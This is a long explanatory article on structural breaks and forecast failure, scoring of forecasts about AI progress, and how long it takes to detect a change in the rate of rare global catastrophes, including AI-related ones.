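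The test is limited by the number of comparisons. The 37 years before the last three contain 35 runs of three, so the strongest possible result is that the final run is the most extreme of 36. That would happen by chance about 3% of the time, even if the runs did not overlap. When Hansen applied the test to the last three years of the US output data, which included the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, the probabilities for eight forecasting equations ranged from 2% to 95%. Only one was below 5%, and it rose to 29% in a more refined version of the test. Hansen saw no evidence of instability.

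### Breaks that look like permanent shocks

Ignoring a break can also distort conclusions about ordinary years. Economists in the 1980s debated whether shocks to the economy fade or last. In one model, output fluctuates around a steady trend and returns to it after a recession. In the other, output has what econometricians call a unit root. It follows y(t) = y(t − 1) + drift + shock, so every shock shifts the whole future path.

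Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests confuse a trend that has broken once with a unit root, a process in which shocks have permanent effects. Suppose, for example, that observations vary independently around 0 for a century and then around 10 for another century, with a standard deviation of 1. Within each century, a shock in one year has no effect on the next. But someone who assumes a single average of about 5 sees a hundred years below it followed by a hundred years above it, and calculates a correlation of about 0.96 between one year and the next. The series therefore looks as if shocks hardly ever fade, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

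When Perron allowed for a drop in the level at the 1929 crash and a change in slope after 1973, most of the US series in the study no longer appeared to have a unit root. In those series, only these two shocks had lasting effects. Critics objected that Perron treated the break dates as known in advance, although everyone had already seen what happened in those years. Hansen raised the same objection about 1974. Later versions of the test search for the break date and use stricter thresholds.

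If a series fluctuates around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 1, a forecast for 25 years ahead is about as accurate as one for next year, as long as no new break occurs. If the series has a unit root, so that a permanent shock of the same typical size arrives every year, the standard deviation of the forecast error after 25 years is √25 = 5. A forecaster who mistakes one old break for a unit root will therefore greatly underestimate how informative the record is. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a series with a unit root can move to a new level and stay there for decades without any change in the underlying process.

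### Why a detected break does not identify its cause

The date of a break is usually imprecise, even when the evidence for the break is convincing. For the US output equation, the best estimate was the last quarter of 1980. The most common method of calculating a 90% interval gave 1979 to 1982, and a more conservative one gave 1981 to 2011, a period that contains many possible causes. Casini and Perron report that the common method's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small, while the conservative method's are more reliable but can cover the entire sample even when the break is large.

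A narrow interval would not show what caused a break, because several things can change at once and some of the apparent change may come from defects in the model. Hansen notes that leaving out an important variable can make the remaining coefficients appear to shift. For example, if people suddenly use a technology twice as much, accidents per year may jump even if the risk per use stays the same. Poor data can also create an apparent break. Christina Romer argued that the US economy seemed to become more stable after the Second World War largely because the prewar economy had been badly measured.

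A researcher who finds a break can let the model's parameters shift at that date, and the model will then fit the past well. Hansen asks what such a model can predict. If an unexplained event changed the parameters once, nothing in the model rules out another next year. To extrapolate with any confidence, the researcher needs a theory of what caused the change, and evidence for it from outside the time series.

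## Forecast failure in economic models and in predictions about AI

Some structural breaks damage forecasts far more than others. Economists have good reason to study the difference, because their models have often failed when governments most needed them, as in the recession of 2008. Clements and Hendry conclude in *Forecasting with Breaks* that the effect of a break depends on which features of the model change. The most damaging break is usually a location shift, a change in the long-run average of the series.

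### Why a location shift ruins forecasts

A one-lag autoregression, in which each value depends partly on the one before it, is enough to show the result:

y(t) = μ + ρ × [y(t − 1) − μ] + e(t).

Here μ is the long-run average, ρ is the persistence and e is a random shock that averages zero. If ρ is 0.5, half of any departure from the average carries over to the next year. A forecaster who knows μ and ρ predicts everything except the shock, so the forecast errors also average zero.

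Suppose the long-run average moves to μ* and the forecaster does not notice. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

average error = (1 − ρ) × (μ* − μ).

The forecasts now miss in the same direction every year, and they go on missing until the forecaster revises μ. If the persistence changes to ρ* and the average stays put, the result is different:

average error = (ρ* − ρ) × average of [y(t − 1) − μ] = 0.

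The series still spends its time above and below μ in equal measure, so the extra errors cancel.

Suppose a series has an average of 100, a persistence of 0.5 and shocks with a standard deviation of 10. If the average rises to 120, the forecasts are on average 10 too low every year. If the persistence instead falls to 0 or rises to 0.8, the forecasts remain right on average and the typical error grows from 10 to 11.2, which few people would notice in a short record.

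However, a change in persistence is harmless to the average forecast only if it does not change the long-run average. Software often uses the form y(t) = c + ρ × y(t − 1) + e(t) for the same model, where c is 50 in this example. If ρ rises to 0.6 while c stays at 50, the long-run average becomes 50 / (1 − 0.6) = 125, and the forecasts are 12.5 too low.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) extends the argument to models with many variables. As long as the world is stationary, leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise but does not bias them, because the missing variable's influence averages out. After a location shift, however, even a model that was exactly right until the break fails, so a good fit to history does not protect against forecast failure.

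Professional forecasters make this mistake for years at a time. The statistical software vendor Timberlake gives two examples: the UK Office for Budget Responsibility's productivity forecasts and the European Central Bank's core inflation forecasts. Both kept missing in the same direction long after the data had shifted.

### Simple forecasts that adapt quickly

The crudest alternative is to predict that next year will be the same as this year. Another is to keep the model but add its latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. Here is how both perform on average after the shift from 100 to 120.

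| Years after the shift | Average outcome | Original model | No-change forecast | Model plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115 | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 107.5 | 115 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 110 | 120 | 120 |

None of the methods in the table predicts the shift. The two simple methods recover from it because they either don't use a fixed estimate of the old average or cancel it out.

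When there is no shift, the original model is the most accurate of the three. Its typical error is 10, compared with 11.5 for the no-change forecast and 14.1 for the corrected model, which carries last year's random shock into this year's forecast. Long after the shift, the original model's typical error is also 14.1, so for a shift of this size the corrected model does no better. Castle and colleagues describe such methods as insurance, and report that they improve forecasts when the shift is large relative to the ordinary noise.

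In a test on British data, models fitted to 1958–2007 were used to forecast year-on-year economic growth, one quarter ahead, from 2008 to mid-2011. A plain autoregression predicted growth 1.1 percentage points too high on average, and its root mean square error (a measure of typical error that penalizes big misses) was 1.65 points. Adding the last forecast error to each new forecast cut this to 0.98. A larger model that also used inflation and interest rates did worse, at 2.04, but the same model rewritten in terms of changes scored 1.14. Although the no-change forecast was almost unbiased, its error of 1.61 was barely lower than the autoregression's. The old models were still somewhat useful, since the best forecasts kept their estimates of how the economy moves and dropped their fixed estimate of where it settles.

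Intercept correction made forecasts of unemployment after the same recession worse. For 2009 to 2014, it raised the typical error of a model of unemployment and interest rates from 0.90 to 1.10 points, because there was no location shift to correct. Output had fallen by 6%, and a model based only on economic growth predicted a large rise in unemployment, but the rate rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Castle and colleagues point to the Bank of England's deep cuts in interest rates, which their model took into account. A break in one series can leave a closely related series unchanged if people respond to the break.

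Older, simpler methods are also well regarded outside economics. In *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note that exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, is robust and less likely than complex methods to fit noise.

### How much of the old record to keep

A forecaster who suspects a break can also discard the data from before it and estimate the average from the rest. The new estimate is unbiased, but it varies a lot by chance because it rests on few observations. Including older data reduces this variation but biases the estimate toward the old average. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before the break can still improve a forecast.

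The condition is simple when only the average changes. With n observations after the break and m before it, pooling them beats using the new ones alone if

(true difference between the averages)² < σ² × (1/n + 1/m).

Pooling the years before and after a break gives a better forecast, on average, than using only the later years if the Chow statistic from the previous section, calculated with the true difference, is below 1. But a researcher who names the break date in advance reports a break only when the statistic exceeds 3.84. Between these two values, a shift is large enough to make the pooled forecast worse but too small for the test to detect reliably. In a 40-year record with a standard deviation of 1 and three years after the break, pooling does harm once the true difference exceeds 0.60, but the researcher reports a break only if the observed difference exceeds 1.18.

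A forecaster can also keep the old data but give it less weight. If the true difference in that record is 0.8, the mean squared error of the estimated new average is 0.57 using all 40 years and 0.33 using only the last three. Giving the old average one-third of the weight and the average of the last three years two-thirds lowers the error to 0.22. If the true difference is 3, the best weight on the old average falls below 4%. The forecaster does not know the true difference and has to guess it from three observations or from some theory of the break. Even so, a forecaster who is sure that a break has occurred should usually give the old record some weight at first, unless there is reason to think the break was very large.

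### Three methods and one artificial shift

Real breaks come with other complications, so it helps to create one. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, generated artificial monthly series of 144 observations each, in five batches of 300. They then made copies that were identical except for one jump in the level, three times as large as the typical series' standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

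- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.
- AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing and fits it to the whole history.
- NHITS is a small neural network that sees only the latest 18 months.

The table gives their average errors, scaled so that 1 is about the error of repeating last year's values in the original data.

| When the level jumped | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
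|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

NHITS was the most accurate method on undisturbed data. A jump six months before the forecast almost tripled its error, while AutoETS had nearly absorbed the same jump. AutoETS never quite forgets an old jump, however, because it fits the entire history, and a small penalty remains even after six years. (The figure for NHITS at 18 months is imprecise, since the batches differed widely.)

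One month after the jump, every method forecasts badly, because a single odd month could be a new level or a fluke and no way of weighting past data can distinguish the two. When the jump comes after the forecast, the three methods are about equally wrong, so the choice of method matters mainly when the data already include a break from recent months or years. Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that makes the software, but they report that this experiment came out as expected, and the pattern follows directly from how much history each method uses.

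### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts about AI mostly rely on judgment, so the algebra does not apply to them directly. But a run of misses in one direction is a warning sign for them too, and their record since 2021 contains such a run.

Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt then ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell far out in the optimistic tail of the forecasts. By the second year machine learning researchers had adjusted, but superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, still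 guessed too low.

The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

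| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined result is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of that result.

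The Olympiad question also makes the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress look stronger than it is. Forecasters had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. Without it, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. The superforecasters still look much too cautious. The experts look less bad, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

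The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that forecasters are generally too conservative about new technology would have made them worse.

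Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than individual forecasters, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

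Simple methods did well in both the British growth data and the tournament, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the growth data, they outperformed others because they adapted after a break. In the tournament, they did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will likewise score very well until a catastrophe occurs.

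The organizers also wanted to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust. They compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, so neither worried nor unworried participants had a demonstrably better record. The test was not very powerful, though. Even with answers from all 169 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

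### More recent scores

Some forecasters look better in a survey of predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom the AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. The group was unusual in that half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

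| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
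| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, which made that forecast easier than it looks. Even so, these forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, with errors in both directions. Their worst error was about revenue, which many assumed would double or triple in a year but which grew about 4.8-fold. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not significant. As in the tournament, forecasters' long-term beliefs had little relation to their short-term accuracy.

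Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews AI forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and judges them more harshly. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, held up well, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace.

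Todd also scores predictions made as a member of a later forecasting panel. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% a year before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the same panel and reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

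The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize stature by the end of 2027.

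The timing of the review exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Because a benchmark record can only rise, a forecast for December could already have proved too low by October, but not too high. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. But timing does not explain a score of 94% where a relatively bullish forecaster expected 32%.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses, and only one involves a break. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, since the calculation about estimation windows supports a similar compromise when few observations follow a suspected break. The other reason was that Todd misread the usual shape of progress. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from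 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 12% after 10% will guess too low even if the process never changes. Forecast errors alone therefore cannot establish that AI progress broke from its earlier trend. Establishing that requires direct measurements of capability. Todd reports having corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

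### From capability to catastrophe

It is tempting to reason that people who underestimated AI's abilities must also have underestimated its dangers. For a catastrophe that requires some advanced capability, the estimate has two parts:

chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that the capability exists by then × chance of catastrophe if it does.

An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI depends on the chance that a capability arrives and the chance of a catastrophe once it exists. Benchmark forecasts test only the first. In 2022, a forecaster might have given a capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and put the chance of a catastrophe within the period at 20% once it existed, for an overall estimate of 2%. If the capability arrives and the forecaster sees no reason to change the second number, the estimate rises to 20%. This is the best version of the argument that faster progress than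 forecast should raise estimates of risk, and anyone whose low estimate of near-term risk rested on slow progress ought to accept it.

The argument is much weaker over a long period. If the same forecaster had given the capability a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, the estimate for the century would have been 18%, and the early arrival would raise it only to 20%. Much of the tournament's disagreement about extinction concerned 2100, so a participant could be badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad and still have little reason to revise a long-run estimate.

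The second part might also change. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but by Lucas's argument, people may also take more precautions as the danger grows. We can't tell from benchmark scores which effect is larger.

A few resolved questions concern danger more directly. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and the rating did rise. The forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. They underestimated how dangerous a misused model could be, which is more relevant than a mathematics score, but they were not forecasting whether anyone would be harmed. The same group expected public concern to grow much more than it did, which is worrying if concern prompts precautions.

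Forecasts of AI's broader effects have a mixed record. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and by Todd's account they were right. Someone who had scaled up every AI forecast to match the benchmark surprises would have overestimated the effect on GDP and employment.

There is also little evidence on whether forecasters who do well on ordinary questions do well on unusual ones. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting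 Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their performance declines on other kinds.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will provide a good deal of evidence about the accuracy of their views on AI capability. Questions about catastrophe will provide much less evidence unless one occurs. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% and another at 0.1%, a catastrophe would favor the first forecast by a factor of 10, while the absence of one would favor the second by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.

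## How many years it takes to detect a change in the rate of rare catastrophes

If AI changes the rate of catastrophes, the change will eventually show up in counts of them, but how long that takes depends on how rare they are. Jacob Steinhardt's post *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* takes death tolls from Wikipedia's lists and divides each by the world population when the event began. Of the events on these lists, 85 killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Only 17 killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and 11 of those have happened since 1500. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the post, gives their dates and sizes.

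| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican smallpox epidemic | 1519–1520 | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic (Mexico) | 1545–1548 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine (India) | 1630–1632 | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine (India) | 1783–1784 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine (India) | 1789–1793 | 1.2% |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% |
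| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 1.1% |
| 1918 flu pandemic | 1918–1920 | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% |

The rate of roughly 0.02 per year is based on these 11 events, and it is sensitive to errors in the death tolls because eight of the events are only just above the threshold. If the true tolls were all 30% lower, only three events would remain. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, found that Wikipedia's tolls tend to be too high. Fabiano's preferred estimate for the 1918 flu is 17.5 million deaths, or 0.92% of humanity, which would take it off the list. The count could also be too low. The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 isn't on the list, but it would qualify at about 30 million deaths, which is within the range of historians' estimates.

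The full list has only six events between 230 BCE and 1500. If the rate were constant, the chance of so few events before 1500 and so many after would be less than 1 in 1,000, so a naive test would indicate a large break when the cause is reporting bias in the older records.

### Steinhardt's tests for a constant rate

Steinhardt tested for changes using the wider set of events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, counted by decade from 1500 to 1900. The Ljung-Box test checks whether the count in one decade is correlated with the counts in earlier decades, and the Wald-Wolfowitz test checks whether high and low decades form longer or shorter runs than chance would produce. Neither test rejected a constant rate. The p-values were 0.36 and 0.26, meaning that a constant process would produce patterns at least this unusual 36% and 26% of the time.

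This is weak evidence that the rate was constant. By Steinhardt's figures, about 20 of the 51 events since 1500 came after 1900, which leaves about 30 for the four centuries tested. If the rate had doubled in 1700, even a test for a rise at exactly that date would detect it less than 60% of the time with so few events. Steinhardt's tests look for irregularities in general, so they would probably do worse. Seismologists have had a similar problem with great earthquakes. *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (2012) points out that nobody can calculate a test's power without specifying an alternative to the constant-rate model, and that most studies of earthquake clusters had not specified one.

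The period Steinhardt tested also leaves out the largest swings in the record. The wider set contains many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 than before 1850, and very few after 1950. Steinhardt again suspects that reporting bias explains the increase, and calls the analysis inconclusive on whether the rate changes over time.

The last event in the table ended in 1945, and the 81 years since then without another are not very unusual. At a constant rate of 0.02 events per year, there is a 20% chance of a gap at least that long. Three earlier gaps in the table were longer: 82 years before the Deccan famine, 137 years after it and 83 years before the famine of 1876.

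### How long a rise would take to detect

Suppose the rate doubles today, from 0.02 to 0.04 per year, and an observer who knows the old rate exactly starts counting. At the old rate, the expected number of catastrophes in 25 years is 0.5. The Poisson process gives the chance of each count:

P(2 or more) = 1 − exp(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 9.0%

P(3 or more) = 1 − exp(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 1.4%.

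Treating two catastrophes as evidence of a change would produce false alarms too often for a 5% test, so the observer has to wait for a third. If the rate has doubled, the expected number of catastrophes is 1, and the chance of three or more is only 8%. The same calculation gives the power to detect a change over other periods and for larger rises.

| Years of counting | Catastrophes needed | Power if the rate doubles | Power if it rises fivefold | Power if it rises tenfold |
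|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% | 26% | 59% |
| 25 | 3 | 8% | 46% | 88% |
| 50 | 4 | 14% | 73% | 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 21% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 450 | 15 | 79% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If catastrophes happen about once every 50 years, it takes about 450 years to detect a doubling of the rate with roughly 80% power. By then, there would have been about 18 catastrophes instead of 9. A tenfold rise would probably be obvious within 25 years, but about five catastrophes would have happened by then, so counting catastrophes can't provide an early warning.

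These figures are also optimistic, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. Eleven events in 526 years give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.010 to 0.037 events per year. If the observer must estimate the old rate from those 11 events, detecting a doubling with 80% power takes more than a thousand years.

An alarm set to go off at three catastrophes in 25 years would have gone off twice since 1500. Three famines struck India between 1769 and 1789, and the Chinese famines, the First World War and the flu pandemic all began between 1907 and 1918. After the Indian famines, there was no catastrophe for 83 years. The false alarm rate of 1.4% applies to one 25-year period chosen in advance, but checking every possible 25-year period would turn up about one such cluster in five centuries on average, even if the rate never changed. If one catastrophe helps to cause the next, as Steinhardt thinks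 famines and epidemics often do, there will be more false alarms.

A fall in the rate is also hard to detect. Even if catastrophes stopped completely, it would take 150 years to reject the old rate at the 5% level.

### What an empty record rules out

The 150-year figure comes from a general rule for events that have never happened. Setting the Poisson formula for a quiet stretch, exp(−rate × T), to 5% and solving for the rate gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

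rate = 3.0 / T.

Doctors know a version of this as the rule of three. After n operations without a particular complication, its probability could still be as high as 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from new operations.

Steinhardt found no catastrophe caused by technology alone. If that is true of the whole period since 1500, the rule of three puts the rate of such catastrophes below 3/526, or about 0.57% per year. This ceiling depends on counting the two world wars as wars rather than as effects of industrial technology. It is also not very reassuring, because a rate that high would mean a 43% chance of at least one technological catastrophe in a century.

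The record for recent AI is far too short to give a useful ceiling. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe, so the ceiling is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes per year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one each year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so the record rules out almost no one's estimate. Lowering the ceiling to the historical rate of 0.02 would take 150 years without a catastrophe.

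People sometimes mistake such a ceiling for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's risk, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. If doctors start by expecting the two agents to be about equally risky, a Bayesian calculation can put the new agent's risk at 0.022%. But the result depends heavily on this starting expectation, called the prior. Even among priors that statisticians consider neutral, the calculated upper limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8%.

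Using the ceiling as a cautious estimate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false positive rate is set at the ceiling of 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disease is below 2%, which is less than the roughly 5% given by the authors' best estimate of 1/14,000. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that trials did not observe, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the results can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

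The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is what is in dispute. If the rate varies, the ceiling applies only to its average over the period. A ceiling of 0.57% per year over 526 years allows three expected events, which need not be spread evenly. A rate that was zero until 2022 and has been 0.5 catastrophes per year since then would have produced two expected events so far. That is within the limit, so the long quiet record could not be used to estimate next year's risk.

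### The age of humanity as evidence

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same reasoning to a much longer record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. They conclude that the probability is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

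The survivorship problem is most serious here because only a surviving species can make the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this by assuming that the ability to do science appears by chance at a constant rate, which changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, most of the species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly and would have a short past. The long human past is therefore still evidence of a low risk. This argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible.

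The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore exclude man-made risks, because people who lived 100,000 years ago did not face nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. They use the Cuban missile crisis to show that such risks can exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most conservative bound for natural causes.

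In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that even natural risks have changed, because civilization has changed what natural events can do. Moderate solar storms were harmless for most of human history but can now damage power grids and satellites. Between 1990 and 2018, seven asteroid or meteor impacts prompted a military reaction, and in a crisis a government might mistake one for a nuclear attack. Baum is also more concerned with the collapse of civilization, which has existed for only about 10,000 years, than with extinction.

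Baum uses a different formula, 1/(3n), for events that have never happened. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it gives a 0.4% annual probability of nuclear catastrophe, while the rule of three gives 3.9%. The results differ ninefold only because Baum's formula gives a point estimate and the rule of three gives a ceiling.

The bound still has some use despite Baum's criticism, because it shows how much the risk must have risen for a higher estimate to be right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that anyone who puts the annual risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold. The old record can't rule out a break that large.

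### Ways to get more data

The most common remedy for too few events is to count smaller ones. In Steinhardt's data, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity within a decade occurred at about 0.08 per year, four times the rate for the 1% threshold. At that rate, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take a little over a century. Counting near misses and small AI incidents is an extreme version of this approach.

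The remedy works only if the rates of small and large events change in the same proportion. Earthquakes show that this can fail, or at least be hard to verify, even with plentiful data. *Are megaquakes clustered?* (2012) examined a catalog of 1,761 large earthquakes over 112 years and found clustering below magnitude 7.3 but no significant clustering above it. When the researchers split the catalog at the end of 1955, the earthquakes in each half looked random, but their rates differed. *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes* (2013) found nearly the reverse. The earthquakes looked random with any minimum magnitude from 7.0 to 8.3, but the 20 or so most powerful did not.

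Smaller catastrophes are also easier to miss. In Steinhardt's data, the frequency of events that kill at least 1% of humanity is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed. If that pattern continued down to 0.1%, the data would show 0.2 such events per year instead of 0.08. Steinhardt suggests that the pattern may be different for smaller events, or that people recorded fewer of them. If records were incomplete, better reporting could look like a rising rate. The research website Our World in Data describes its dataset of famines that killed at least 100,000 people as more of a catalogue than a source of precise statistics.

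Using a longer record avoids lowering the threshold, but it requires the distant past to have followed the same process as the recent past. It also requires evidence that doesn't depend on written records. Geologists sometimes have such evidence. In *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 years of lake sediment from the Himalaya to show that large earthquakes follow a Poisson process with some clustering, rather than the regular cycles that earlier models had assumed.

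Genetic evidence is the closest equivalent for human catastrophes. According to Fabiano, it suggests that the breeding population outside Africa shrank by 40 to 90% at some point between 120,000 and 20,000 years ago. But the decline took place over hundreds of generations, so it may not have been a catastrophe in the sense of mass death within a decade. Even a perfect ancient record would only establish the old rate, so detecting a recent change would still require new events.

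Combining different kinds of catastrophe also increases the count, as Steinhardt's 11 events already do. This approach assumes that the rates of all the kinds change together, which they did not in the 20th century. On Steinhardt's wider list, famines fell from nine in the first half of the century to one in the second, wars from five to one, and epidemics only from two to one. Researchers dispute whether the decline in wars is more than luck. Our World in Data also reports that famine deaths have been low by historical standards for the last four decades.

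Six of the 11 catastrophes since 1500 were famines. If better farming and food storage have ended famines on that scale, the rate from the remaining causes is about 0.01 per year. A new technology that added 0.01 catastrophes per year would double that rate, but the total would only return to its historical level of about 0.02, so a test of the combined count would show no change.

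## The dispute over whether large wars became rarer after 1945

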